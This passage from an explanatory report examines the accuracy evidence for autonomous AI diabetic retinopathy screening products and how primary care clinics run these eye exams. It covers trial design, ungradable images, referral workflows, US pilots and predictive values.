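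Sensitivity and specificity in these trials generally cover only the people who got a result from both the software and the experts. In the IDx-DR trial, the software could not grade 33 patients whom the experts could, and ten of the 33 had more-than-mild disease. Sensitivity falls from 87 to 83 percent if those ten count as missed, but rises to 88 percent if the clinic sends every ungradable patient to a specialist. The software's sensitivity in a clinic therefore depends partly on what the staff do when it gives no result.

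Another 40 patients in that trial had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would drop to 80.7 percent if the software had been wrong about every one of them, which is an unlikely worst case.

The denominator of the gradable share also leaves out patients whose professional photographs the reading center could not grade, who often have the eyes that are hardest to photograph. Nearly half of the 73 patients excluded from the IDx-DR analysis had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those included. In the AEYE-DS desktop study, a gradable share of 99.1 percent implies that the software could not grade photographs from only about four people, yet 69 of the 531 enrolled are missing from the accuracy figures, so most of them must have been left out for other reasons.

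### Severe disease, known disease and other disease

Patients at the greatest risk of losing their sight were rare in every trial. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, but a system that misses one in ten such patients would still have about a 19 percent chance of flagging all 16. Of the 973 eyes from the EyeArt trial that Lim and colleagues could analyze, one had severe non-proliferative disease and 11 had proliferative disease. Swelling at the center of the retina is harder to see in a flat photograph. Optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section, showed it in 19 of the IDx-DR patients, and the software flagged 16 of them.

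The IDx-DR and AEYE-DS trials excluded people with known retinopathy, as the products' indications do. The EyeArt trial did not collect patients' history of retinopathy, though it excluded those who had been treated for it. In 2024 Abràmoff and colleagues objected to validation studies that include patients already in care for the disease, because these patients have the kinds of damage that doctors find easily. They did not name the studies, and Abràmoff's company competes with the makers of the other two products, but the objection is sound, because a test of whether software can find undiagnosed disease should use people who have not already been diagnosed.

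Even a well-chosen study group represents only one round of screening. Patients with confirmed retinopathy leave the screening pool, so the disease becomes rarer in later rounds and a smaller share of positive results is correct. In the AEYE-DS desktop study, 12 percent of patients had the disease and 60 percent of positive results were correct.

The trials provide little evidence about what happens to patients with other eye diseases. In the IDx-DR trial, the software flagged five of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 with signs associated with macular degeneration. EyeArt reported vision-threatening retinopathy in an eye with a blocked central vein and in another with a swollen optic disc. Both results were wrong about retinopathy, but they would have sent patients to a doctor they needed to see. A clinic cannot rely on this, since about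 half of the patients with other signs in the IDx-DR trial got a negative result.

The trials also measured whether the software gave the right answer on one day, and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. Hanhart and colleagues note that the wider research on these systems mostly measures diagnostic performance and screening efficiency rather than vision saved.

### Who decides the right answer

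The choice of reference standard can change a sensitivity figure more than the choice of software. The best demonstration is the 2024 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues of LumineticsGo, a version of the Digital Diagnostics system for a cheaper handheld camera. LumineticsGo had no FDA authorization when the trial was published. The trial enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites. The software found 97.3 percent of the diseased eyes when judged against expert readings of the same handheld photographs, but 79.6 percent when judged against readings of wide-field images and cross-sectional scans.

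The software gave the same answers in both comparisons. The handheld camera photographs a smaller part of the retina at lower contrast, so some damage does not appear in the picture. Experts who read only that picture also miss the damage and mark the software's negative result as correct. The experts found only 67.2 percent of the diseased eyes when they used the handheld images.

A company that compares its software with doctors reading the same photographs will therefore tend to report higher accuracy. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97 percent sensitivity in a laboratory test where the experts graded the same images as the software, ten points higher than in the pivotal trial. The result also depends on which expert does the grading. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the same software output was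 counted as right or wrong depending on which expert the researchers asked.

The handheld trial also has the most concerning results of any company study here. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, 12 of them because of swelling at the center of the retina. The researchers note that none of these patients had symptoms of vision loss and none of the eyes qualified for immediate treatment. If every eye the software could not grade counts as an error, sensitivity falls to 64.5 percent. The trial still met its goal, because it again only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 percent or lower, and the lower confidence limit was 75.1 percent.

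Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a less sensitive test can still find more disease if more people take it. They multiply the share of diseased patients whom the software flags, the share of patients whose images it can grade, and the share of the population that gets the exam. By this measure, the handheld version needs to reach only 7 percent more people than the desktop version to find as many patients with retinopathy. The calculation is correct, and a cheap camera could easily reach that many more people. But the calculation counts only disease found and leaves out the harm when a patient with a false negative skips an eye doctor's exam they would otherwise have had. The argument is strongest in clinics where most patients currently get no exam.

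### Comparing the software with doctors

Judging the systems fairly also requires knowing how well doctors do. Lim and colleagues had ophthalmologists examine 521 of the EyeArt trial's participants through widened pupils, the usual way to look for retinopathy. General ophthalmologists identified 35 of the 170 eyes with more-than-mild disease, or 21 percent. Retina specialists identified 22 of 37, or 59 percent. EyeArt flagged about 97 percent of such eyes in both groups, counting ungradable eyes as positive because the clinic would refer them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors' sensitivity ranged from 33 to 73 percent.

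However, the doctors almost never called a healthy eye diseased. General ophthalmologists correctly cleared 607 of 608 healthy eyes, while EyeArt cleared 525. The doctors seem to have required stronger evidence of disease. Most of the disease they missed must have been moderate, since few eyes in the study had anything worse. A few small hemorrhages are enough to put an eye at level 35. But some of the eyes with moderate disease also had swelling near the center of the retina, so the misses can't be assumed harmless. Eyenuk's chief executive co-authored the study.

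For this disease, at this threshold, the software is probably better than an eye doctor at finding early damage, so the result weakens the assumption that a doctor's exam is the safer choice. An eye doctor can still notice other problems in the eye. Any camera-based system can also miss damage outside the area it photographs, as EyeArt did in at least one of the seven eyes it wrongly cleared. In each of those seven eyes, only one of the four wide-field images showed any damage.

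A clinic can also have a specialist check the software's output. Kim and colleagues cite a workflow of this kind at Stanford that reached 95.5 percent sensitivity and 98.2 percent specificity. The specialist removed most of the false alarms, but the clinic gave up the immediate, unreviewed result that makes the software autonomous.

### Results in routine care

Trials have paid coordinators and enroll only patients who agree to take part. For years, the most prominent independent test in the United States was a 2021 comparison of seven algorithms on stored photographs of almost 24,000 veterans. Sensitivity ranged from about 51 to 86 percent, and the researchers did not say which result belonged to which company. The algorithms are now at least five years old, so the figures do not describe current products. The comparison still shows how widely commercial systems differed when outsiders tested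 them on the same photographs.

A much larger early study gave a better result, but the company ran it. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reports 91.3 percent sensitivity and 91.1 percent specificity across 101,710 patient visits at 404 primary care clinics. Those visits averaged more than eight photographs each, whereas a clinic using the current product takes four.

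In routine care, poor photographs may be a bigger problem than misread ones. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12 to 43 percent of images were ungradable with cameras that do not require dilation. In a study described by The Hospitalist, the ungradable rate was 42.5 percent at primary care sites and 14.5 percent at specialty clinics. At the primary care rate, software with 87 percent sensitivity would detect only about half of the patients with disease, assuming disease was equally common among patients whose images it could not grade. Detecting the rest would depend on the clinic arranging a repeat exam or referral. No pivotal trial had an ungradable rate close to 42.5 percent, but the trials let operators retake photographs and use dilating drops.

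When the photographs are good, accuracy seems to hold up. Hanhart and colleagues cite a pooled analysis with 87.7 percent sensitivity and 90.6 percent specificity, almost the same as in the IDx-DR trial. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 percent sensitivity and 93.5 percent specificity for EyeArt in 498 patients in a Spanish screening program. But the study took place in a hospital eye department, used software licenses from Eyenuk, and compared the results with ophthalmologists' diagnoses rather than a reading center's. The software also tended to overstate how severe the disease was.

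Recent evidence on US patients still comes mainly from the manufacturers. AEYE Health's 2026 paper reports trials that ended in 2023, and company employees wrote much of it. *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2026 review, draws heavily on studies from India, China and Australia, and despite its title it includes several in which researchers ran an algorithm on stored images. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that little published data existed on how such algorithms perform in clinical use. Independent head-to-head tests are also scarce. Grzybowski and Brona (2021) counted only two before their own in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*.

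The pivotal trials still have value as evidence even though companies funded them. IDx paid for its trial and Abràmoff was affiliated with the company, but an outside contractor locked the software and held the results, so IDx had no access to either until the trial ended. The reading center worked independently, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance. These safeguards make it hard to tamper with the results. They do less to stop a company from choosing favorable sites, patients or success thresholds. Nobody outside the company has to repeat the trial after the product changes.

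### Differences between patients and cameras

The trials found few differences in accuracy between groups of patients, but most were too small to detect any but very large ones. The AEYE-DS desktop study reports that sex, race, age and blood sugar had no effect on sensitivity, but only 57 people across all those groups had the disease. The analyzed IDx-DR group included only 12 Asian patients. In the 2024 handheld trial, the difference in specificity between men and women just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.057, with a cutoff of 0.05). It is accurate to say that these trials found no bias, but they don't show that the software works equally well for everyone.

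Groups differ more in how many of their members are missing from the accuracy figures. In Abràmoff and colleagues' counts from the IDx-DR trial, about 13 percent of Black participants were missing from the analysis, compared with 6 percent of everyone else. The paper reports no significant difference by race between patients who could be analyzed and those who could not, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how often the software was the cause, because the counts also include patients without a completed expert grading. Patients 65 or older were also missing more often than younger patients, at 12 versus 6 percent in the IDx-DR trial and 16 versus 6 percent in the handheld trial. Cataracts probably explain part of this age difference. A clinic with many older patients should expect more ungradable results than the trials reported overall.

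How much the camera affects accuracy depends on the product. When Eyenuk tested a newer version of EyeArt on 246 people, sensitivity was 95.9 percent with a Canon camera and 94.4 percent with a Topcon, and specificity was 86.4 and 91.1 percent, respectively, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*. AEYE-DS did about equally well on its desktop and handheld cameras. The Digital Diagnostics software's patient-level sensitivity was almost six percentage points lower with the handheld RetinaVue than with the Topcon, even though the company had adapted the software to the new camera. A vendor that claims its software works with handheld cameras therefore has to support that claim separately for each camera model.

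### What to ask a vendor

A clinic does not need a statistician to test an accuracy claim. It can ask the vendor these questions and expect written answers:

1. How many people with the disease did the trial include, and how many did the software find? "53 of 57" is more informative than "93 percent."
2. Did the trial use the version and the camera that we would be buying? If not, what did the company test after the change, and on how many people?
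3. Who determined the right answer, and did they see more of the retina than the software did?
4. Of all the people whose eyes the operators photographed, how many received a correct result? The vendor should be able to recalculate sensitivity with every ungradable patient counted as a miss.
5. How common was the disease in the trial, and how did the researchers recruit the patients? The clinic can then ask for the predictive values at its own rate of disease.
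6. How many exams were ungradable last quarter at primary care customers of about our size, and how does that figure change for patients over 65?
7. Has anyone without a financial tie to the company tested the product on US patients, and can outside researchers get the trial data? AEYE Health describes its datasets as proprietary, while Abràmoff and colleagues offer theirs on reasonable request.

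## Running the eye exam during a primary care visit

A working clinic may get readable photographs from a much smaller share of its patients than a trial does. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, put cameras in 20 of its clinics over three years. Staff there have run just over 4,000 autonomous eye exams, and only 72 percent gave a result, as Bonavitacola reports in *AAO 2026* (2026). Staff handle every step except reading the photographs, and what happens to patients who don't get a result depends on them.

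| Step | Who usually does it | What that person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patients who are due | Medical assistant, nurse or a central team | Whether the patient has had an eye exam that the record doesn't show |
| Checking eligibility | Medical assistant or nurse | Whether the patient's history or symptoms call for an eye doctor instead |
| Ordering the exam | Physician or other licensed clinician | Whether the exam suits this patient |
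| Explaining the exam | Medical assistant | Whether the patient understands and agrees |
| Taking the photographs | Trained medical assistant or nurse | When to retake a picture and when to stop |
| Reading the photographs | Software | Nothing, since no person takes part |
| Giving the result | Clinician or camera operator | Whether symptoms outweigh a negative result |
| Making the referral | Medical assistant or referral coordinator | Which eye doctor the patient can afford and reach, and how soon |
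| Updating the record | Software link or staff | Whether the result is in the right chart and someone has seen it |

None of the people listed in the table examines the retina, unless the clinic arranges for a specialist to read the images later. Staff can still prevent some harm, for instance by sending a patient with new vision loss straight to an eye doctor.

### Finding patients who are due

*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) follows four US health centers through their first year with LumineticsCore. All the authors worked for its maker, Digital Diagnostics. At two larger centers, central staff ran reports on patients with diabetes, phoned those who were due and booked the exam in advance. At another center, staff went through the day's appointments at a morning meeting. The smallest, a group of independent practices on the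 West Coast, relied on medical assistants to spot eligible patients while taking their vital signs. The centers that contacted patients early had the most success.

Insurers can help clinics find patients who have no eye exam on file. Temple Health in Philadelphia gets a monthly list of these patients from insurers, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *The Temple Health Experience*. Sutter Health's *AI Helps Make Eye Exams Easier, More Accessible* describes offering the exam in northern California to anyone who needed it, whatever the reason for the visit. That should reach patients who come in for a sore knee and never book a diabetes appointment.

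A patient's record may wrongly show that they are due for an eye exam, since an outside eye doctor's report doesn't always reach the clinic. At UI Health, the University of Illinois system in Chicago, an alert appears while the medical assistant prepares the patient for the visit. The assistant then confirms that the patient has not had a dilated exam elsewhere in the past year, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *The Illinois Eye and Ear/UIC Health Experience*.

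Staff next check whether the patient is eligible for the exam. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) gives the eligibility rules for a trial of EyeArt at two clinics of San Ysidro Health in San Diego. Federally qualified health centers are federally funded clinics for people with poor access to care. The exclusions resemble those for LumineticsCore and include a blocked retinal vessel, past eye injections, retinal laser treatment, and eye surgery other than for cataracts. An assistant can ask about most of this in a couple of minutes, but patients don't always remember what an eye doctor told them.

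Some clinics use the exam on fewer patients than the product's indication allows. A health center in Durham, North Carolina, prefers to send patients over 60 or with known eye disease to an eye doctor, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *The Durham Experience*. Older patients have more cataracts, which spoil photographs, and more of the eye diseases that the software doesn't look for. This approach makes sense where eye doctors have openings, but elsewhere it could leave many older patients with no exam.

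### The order and the explanation

A clinician can order the exam for one patient at a time or sign a standing order, a written instruction that lets staff examine everyone who meets set criteria. UI Health uses individual orders. After the assistant confirms that the patient is due, the system prepares orders for the photographs and for an ophthalmology referral, and the assistant sends them to the clinician.

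With a standing order, the assistant can start the exam without waiting for the doctor to order it. The clinician sets the criteria in advance, and the assistant is the last person to consider whether the exam suits the patient. Individual orders better protect patients with complicated eye histories if the clinician checks that the exam is suitable, but a doctor who signs a dozen prepared orders between appointments may add little protection.

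Patients in the San Ysidro trial give formal informed consent because they are taking part in research. In ordinary care, clinics typically treat a retinal photograph like other routine tests, for which spoken agreement is enough, although Texas, for example, requires practitioners to disclose their use of AI. Mass General Brigham tells patients about the software through handouts, pamphlets and posters. UI Health gives educational material to all its patients with diabetes, whether or not they have the AI exam, so that they understand why they still need comprehensive eye exams.

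A useful explanation takes less than a minute. The patient should hear that software will read the photographs, that it looks only for diabetic damage, and that the clinic will arrange another exam if the pictures are too poor. Explaining the exam's purpose also helps. Retina Today's account of the Boston program's early years reports that patients were often reluctant because they didn't know what the exam was for or didn't want to learn that something was wrong. A patient who declines the software still needs a referral to an eye doctor.

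### Taking the photographs

The operator seats the patient at the camera, asks them to look at a target, lines up the eye and takes the picture with a flash. Small pupils are a common obstacle, so staff often dim the room and wait for them to widen. The flash makes the pupils shrink again, which can make the next picture harder to take.

In the San Ysidro trial, the software checks picture quality while the operator is still at the camera, and three unsuccessful attempts count as an ungradable result. The operator has to work out what went wrong each time, since another attempt can fix a problem caused by blinking or movement but not one caused by a cataract.

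Training varies a lot. San Ysidro's operators get two days, including practice and a competency check. At Temple, an ophthalmic technician trains the medical assistants and returns with a refresher when photo quality drops. Temple encourages each office to train only two or three assistants so that each takes enough pictures to stay skilled, although training everyone would better protect the office against absences and departures. Goldstein and colleagues found that naming dedicated operators helped centers keep the skill when staff left.

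Better training for camera operators may improve the pictures. After its first year, Stanford's program in Northern California improved its training and began reporting how much each camera was used. The share of exams that the software could grade rose from 62.3 percent in the first year to 71.2 percent in the second, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues found in *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (2025). The study has no comparison group, so the operators may have improved through practice instead. Even after the gain, nearly three in ten exams gave no result, about the same as in Boston.

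### When the software gives no answer

An ungradable result is a reason for concern, even though it does not show whether the patient has retinopathy. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites research in which half of the patients with ungradable images had significant eye disease. If staff record the result as "no disease found" or plan to try again next year, they leave a high-risk group without an exam.

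Ungradable results can also be the largest source of referrals. In Boston, 18 percent of exams were positive. At that rate, 100 exams would produce 28 ungradable results and 13 to 18 positives, depending on whether the 18 percent is a share of all exams or only of those with a result. More than 40 of the 100 patients would then need an eye doctor, most of them because their photographs could not be graded. A clinic that arranges specialist appointments only for its expected positives will not have enough.

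The simplest response is to refer every such patient. The San Ysidro protocol calls for staff to process the referral to an ophthalmologist within 72 hours, compared with 24 hours for a positive result. Referral adds no work at the camera, but the patient has to make the second trip the exam was meant to avoid.

Clinics can also widen the pupils and try again. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a program that examined 1,052 primary care patients over 18 months. Staff first took pictures without drops. If IDx-DR could not grade them, the patient received 1 percent tropicamide drops and the software analyzed new photographs. The program also used manual overreads, in which a person reads the images.

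Dilating every patient from the start would reduce failed exams, but the drops take perhaps 20 minutes to work and leave patients with blurred near vision and sensitivity to light for hours. In rare cases they cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure. Most patients don't need the drops, which is a reason to dilate only after a failed exam. The clinic then needs someone allowed under state rules to give the drops, a place for the patient to wait, and an operator who is still free after the wait. Patients who drove to the visit may prefer the referral to dilation.

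A human overread takes no extra time for the patient, and an expert can sometimes read a picture that the software rejects. Experts vary in how often they can do this. In the variability study, they called between 3 and 27 percent of images ungradable, depending on the reader. An expert can't detect damage that the picture doesn't show, so some patients will still need an in-person exam.

Two health systems also have eye specialists review images that the software graded successfully. At UI Health, an eye clinician reviews every patient's images within a week, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that the diagnosis is based on this review. The patient has already heard the software's result by then, and the ophthalmology department contacts the patient if the reviewer finds something else.

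EyeArt provides the retinopathy result, and Temple's optometrists check the previous day's images for other eye diseases. If they find none, they don't review that patient's images again for three years. At exams in between, an optometrist enters EyeArt's result in the record without looking at the images. Patients should know whether an optometrist will review their images at each exam.

Both arrangements address the concern that software that checks only for diabetic damage will miss other problems. They also take up specialists' time, and neither department bills for these readings.

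### From the result to the referral

Clinics differ on who gives the patient the result. Some of the centers that Goldstein and colleagues studied let the camera operator do it, while others left positive findings to the clinician. An operator can give the result immediately but may be unable to answer questions about treatment or blood sugar. A clinician can connect the result to the rest of the patient's diabetes care, though a primary care doctor can't check the reading any better than the operator can.

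If the result is negative, the clinician should still judge whether the patient has symptoms that need attention, and should explain that the patient may still have mild retinopathy or another eye disease and should return in a year. If the result is positive, the clinician should say that it may be a false alarm but that a specialist has to check.

Patients may wait for their results even though the software produces them quickly. In a Stanford program with 2,243 patients, the AI workflow delivered results within 48 hours, while the workflows with human readers took up to a week, according to *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program (2023)*. At Temple, most offices tell patients immediately, but some wait until the next primary care appointment. Temple's ophthalmologists object to this delay, which can mean that their coordinator phones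 to book a specialist exam before the patient knows anything is wrong.

The follow-up appointment is easiest to arrange while the patient is still in the building. UI Health used to leave booking to patients, but now the medical assistant books the appointment before they leave. All four centers in Goldstein and colleagues' review did the same for patients with positive results. Three of them had no eye doctors of their own, so they agreed on referral arrangements before the cameras arrived. Temple employs a Spanish-speaking coordinator who spends half of each working week phoning patients with positive or ungradable results.

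A clinic's record system can connect these steps or interrupt them. In the San Ysidro trial, the clinic's Epic record system sends an order to the EyeArt server, which returns a report. The result triggers a referral of the right urgency and prompts the primary care clinician to review and approve it.

AEYE Health (2026) describes a similar Epic link for its handheld system, announced in January. A nurse or medical assistant takes the pictures, the result returns to the chart within seconds, and a positive finding triggers an alert to ophthalmology. The alert only helps if someone in ophthalmology is assigned to respond. A clinic without a link has to enter results by hand, and if it attaches the report as a loose document, the next doctor may not know that the patient tested positive.

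### Choosing the equipment and the schedule

A tabletop camera holds the patient's head steady, and some models align themselves, which suits staff who take pictures only occasionally. It needs a permanent spot, but a small one is enough. Retina Today reports that the Boston program put its cameras in closets, hallways and unused corners. Several exam rooms can share a handheld camera, and staff can bring it to patients, including those who can't easily sit at a table, but the operator has to keep both the camera and the patient still. The clinic also has to choose a camera that its software's indication covers.

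AEYE-DS needs only one image per eye, so imaging is quicker and the operator has fewer chances to fail. LumineticsCore and EyeArt require a second image, which captures more of the retina but also leads to more false alarms. For a clinic with good operators, the difference is probably too small to decide which system to buy.

UI Health usually takes the photographs before the patient sees the clinician, so they can discuss the result in the same visit. When time is short, the assistant takes them afterwards. An exam at the end doesn't delay the doctor, and it suits patients whom the clinician identifies during the visit as needing one. At some centers, a nurse takes the pictures then and also provides diabetes education or instructions for an insulin pump. The risk is that the patient leaves early, or that the doctor is with someone else when the result appears.

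The exam can also have its own appointments. Temple lists the camera in its scheduling system as if it were a clinician, and has found that this works better than fitting pictures into other visits, provided the office takes photographs at least weekly. A rural MaineHealth practice does up to 10 exams a week, some at the end of regular appointments and others in dedicated sessions. Dedicated sessions give the operator steady practice, but they may require the same extra trip that keeps patients from seeing eye doctors.

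A camera in every clinic is most convenient for patients, but it makes sense only if each clinic has enough patients with diabetes to justify the cost and keep the operators in practice. Mass General Brigham chose clinics with at least 500 such patients. One center in Goldstein and colleagues' review placed its cameras in endocrinology and the laboratory, where people with diabetes already go. A small practice without these departments could share a handheld camera with other practices and book patients for the days it has the camera.

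### A clinic in Israel with few failures

*Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AEYE-DS in an endocrinology clinic at Sheba Medical Center. The researchers invited adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes who had come for routine follow-up and had no previously reported retinopathy. One novice operator with an hour of training photographed 256 patients under ordinary room lighting, without eye drops. The software gave a result for 245 (95.7 percent), according to AEYE Health (2026). Staff sent the others to general ophthalmology for a dilated exam. For successful exams, the system wrote a note that the endocrinologist could add to the record.

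This is far better than Boston's 72 percent, and the camera is one likely reason. The clinic used the Topcon NW500, which is newer than the NW400 named in the US clearances of the longer-established products. The software also needed only one picture per eye. If either explains the difference, many US programs could reduce their failures with different equipment. A US clinic should first check that its product's indication covers the NW500.

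The operator may matter as much, because someone who photographs 256 patients for a study gets more practice than an assistant who takes two pictures a week between other jobs. The study had only one operator, so it can't show how much results vary between staff, and it may make the hour of training look more adequate than it is. The patients had also agreed to take part and attended a specialist clinic. Researchers at the hospital designed and ran the study, but it grew out of a collaboration between the company and Sheba's innovation arm.

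The study is good evidence that a busy clinic can get a result for nearly every patient without dilating their pupils, but it doesn't establish that a US primary care office would do the same with an hour of training.

### Why some cameras sit unused

Cameras often go unused because, as *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026) notes, understaffed clinics often can't spare the time to take the pictures. Certified nurse assistants at University of Nebraska clinics complete the exam in only six minutes, according to Ophthalmology Times' *AI screening system increases adherence*, but those minutes fall in the busiest part of their day. In Boston's community clinics, the exam also competes for time with vaccinations and with helping patients find food and housing.

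Boston's total of about 4,000 exams averages roughly 200 per clinic over up to three years, and each clinic has at least 500 patients with diabetes. Some clinics got their cameras late, and some patients already see an eye doctor. Even so, many patients who were due for an exam probably didn't get one, even though their clinic had a camera.

Goldstein and colleagues found that exam numbers rose when a clinical champion took charge. The champion was a doctor or other clinical leader with a role at the exam site who persuaded colleagues and made the exam part of the routine. Two centers began without a champion. After one center brought one in, its monthly exams rose from 8 to 95 in three months, and the other's rose from 16 to 79. An executive champion, usually an administrator who controlled the budget, supported the work. The company also set monthly targets with each center and sent performance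 reports.

Across all four centers, monthly exams rose from 89 at the start to 174 after a year. The two centers' improved figures, 95 and 79, add up to 174, so either those centers had fallen below these figures by the end of the year or the other two were doing almost no exams. The final total is only about two exams per center per working day.

The review is weak evidence for the size of the effect because it covers two centers, has no comparison group and comes from the vendor. The explanation is still plausible, since someone has to notice when the trained assistant leaves and arrange a replacement. A clinic should probably not buy a camera until it knows who will do this.

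Better evidence that the exam reaches more patients comes from Johns Hopkins Medicine. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* compares primary care sites that had adopted the software by 2021 with sites that had not, among more than 17,000 adults with diabetes. From 2019 to 2021, the share of patients who got their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI sites. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients but did not assign the sites at random, and the pandemic disrupted care midway through the period.

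Much of the benefit may come from having a camera where patients already are, rather than from the software. In its earlier program, Mass Eye and Ear placed cameras in three community health centers and had ophthalmologists read the pictures. Retina Today reports that screening rates there improved by about 7 percent compared with similar centers, and that most of the patients had not been getting screened before. That improvement is close to the Hopkins gain. The software adds an immediate answer and reduces specialists' work, which helped the Boston program expand to more than 20 locations.

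The San Ysidro trial should give a clearer answer because it randomly assigns patients to the AI exam or an ordinary referral. Diaz and colleagues plan to analyze 722 patients and hope to raise the share who complete screening from 59 to 69 percent. Both groups get help with booking, so that help won't explain any difference between them. But research assistants take the pictures, so the trial won't show whether busy clinic staff could keep up the work.

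Money and staff also affect which patients benefit. Abràmoff and colleagues report that under-resourced clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt the exam. The American Academy of Ophthalmology is trying to address this with two pilots at federally qualified health centers.

### The Delaware and New Hampshire pilots

The first pilot began in May 2024 at Henrietta Johnson Medical Center in Wilmington, Delaware. The center planned to use EyeArt for two years, and Eyenuk provided it for free, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *New Program to Expand Access to Eye Care for Underserved Delaware Residents*. Staff help patients who need follow-up book appointments through EyeCare America, the academy's public service program, in which volunteer ophthalmologists examine patients at no out-of-pocket cost.

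Ophthalmology Times' *Eyenuk and AAO partner to bring diabetic retinopathy screening to underserved communities* (2024) reports that 26 percent of patients with gradable images tested positive in the first five months. The center has now screened more than 650 patients, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *How Can I Get Involved?*. The academy called the pilot successful in *AI Screening Gains Congressional Attention* (2026). The pilot showed that a health center can run the exam and find disease, but because the software was donated, the pilot is weaker evidence that other centers could afford to do the same.

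The second pilot, at Coös County Family Health Services in northern New Hampshire, is due to run for two years, through December 2028. Head Topics' *New Hampshire FQHC Deploys AI for Diabetes Eye Screening* reports that the Delaware program identified hundreds of people at risk of losing their vision. At the early positive rate, 650 patients would yield at most about 170 positive results, so "hundreds" seems to include more than positive results.

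A patient at Coös County can have the exam during a routine appointment. Staff photograph the eyes, and LumineticsCore gives a result on the spot. If it finds signs of disease, staff refer the patient to EyeCare America and help schedule a visit with a volunteer ophthalmologist licensed in New Hampshire. Timothy Peters, a local ophthalmologist who is helping lead the project, will treat patients at Androscoggin Valley Hospital. People who would otherwise travel a long way for a first exam can then make the trip only if they have a reason to see a specialist.

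EyeCare America accepts eligible uninsured and underinsured adults, so staff need to refer patients with good coverage elsewhere. The program only recently opened to people aged 18 and older (Knights Templar Eye Foundation, *EyeCare America Expands Access to Sight-Saving Eye Care*, 2025), but LumineticsCore is indicated only for people 22 and older. A 20-year-old with type 1 diabetes could qualify for the free specialist exam but should not have the software exam first.

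Ungradable results could put the most strain on the project. The Boston clinics also use LumineticsCore, and at their rates, more than 40 of every 100 patients examined in New Hampshire would need to see an eye doctor, in an area with few eye doctors. The pilot aims to screen at least half of the center's patients with diabetes who are due for an eye exam. If it screened half and matched Boston's 72 percent success rate, only about 36 percent of the patients who were due would get a usable result from the software.

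## Acting on the result

When a clinic acts on an autonomous result, nobody at the visit can tell whether the result is wrong, but the clinic can estimate how many errors to expect. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients with readable photographs, based on the 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity that Abràmoff and colleagues measured in the IDx-DR trial. "Healthy" here means without more-than-mild retinopathy.

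| Of 1,000 patients with readable images | If 10% have the disease | If 24% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 87 | 209 |
| Diseased and missed | 13 | 31 |
| Healthy but flagged | 84 | 71 |
| Healthy and cleared | 816 | 689 |
| Total positive results | 171 | 280 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 51% | 75% |
| Chance that a negative result is correct | 98% | 96% |

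The second column is close to the trial's enriched group, 23.8 percent of whom had the disease. Many clinics will be nearer the first.

A clinic can estimate what share of its patients have the disease from the share of readable exams that come back positive. With these accuracy figures, about 9 percent of readable exams would be positive even if nobody had the disease, and each percentage point of patients who have it adds about 0.8 points. The Boston clinics' 18 percent positive rate would mean that about 11 percent of patients have the disease if the rate is a share of readable exams, or about 20 percent if it is a share of all exams.

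Where the disease is rare, nearly every positive result can be wrong. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* describes a practice that tested a different system on 193 patients, only two of whom needed a referral. The software flagged both of them, but 15 of its 17 positive results were false alarms, even though it wrongly flagged only about 8 percent of the healthy patients, a slightly lower rate than IDx-DR's in its trial.

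### How many appointments the clinic needs

At the 10 percent rate, 171 of the 1,000 patients need to see an eye doctor, nearly half because of a false alarm. Patients with unreadable photographs add to that total. At Boston's 72 percent success rate, there would be about 390 of them for every 1,000 readable exams.

At the trial's 96 percent success rate, only about 40 patients would have unreadable photographs. Better photography could therefore save specialists about 350 appointments, while eliminating the software's false alarms would save 84.

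If a clinic with 500 diabetes patients, the minimum at the Boston sites, examined everyone once a year, it would make about 200 referrals a year at Boston's success rate, or about four a week. National programs abroad are a poor guide to how many referrals a US clinic should expect. According to *Save our Sight (SOS)*, the UK screened 2.23 million people in 2018 and made about 64,000 referrals, under 3 percent. That program invites the same people back regularly, while a US clinic may be starting with patients who have gone years without an exam.

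### What to tell the patient

IDx-DR's report includes an instruction to either refer the patient or rescreen in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The report does not give the probability that its result is correct, so the clinician has to estimate it.

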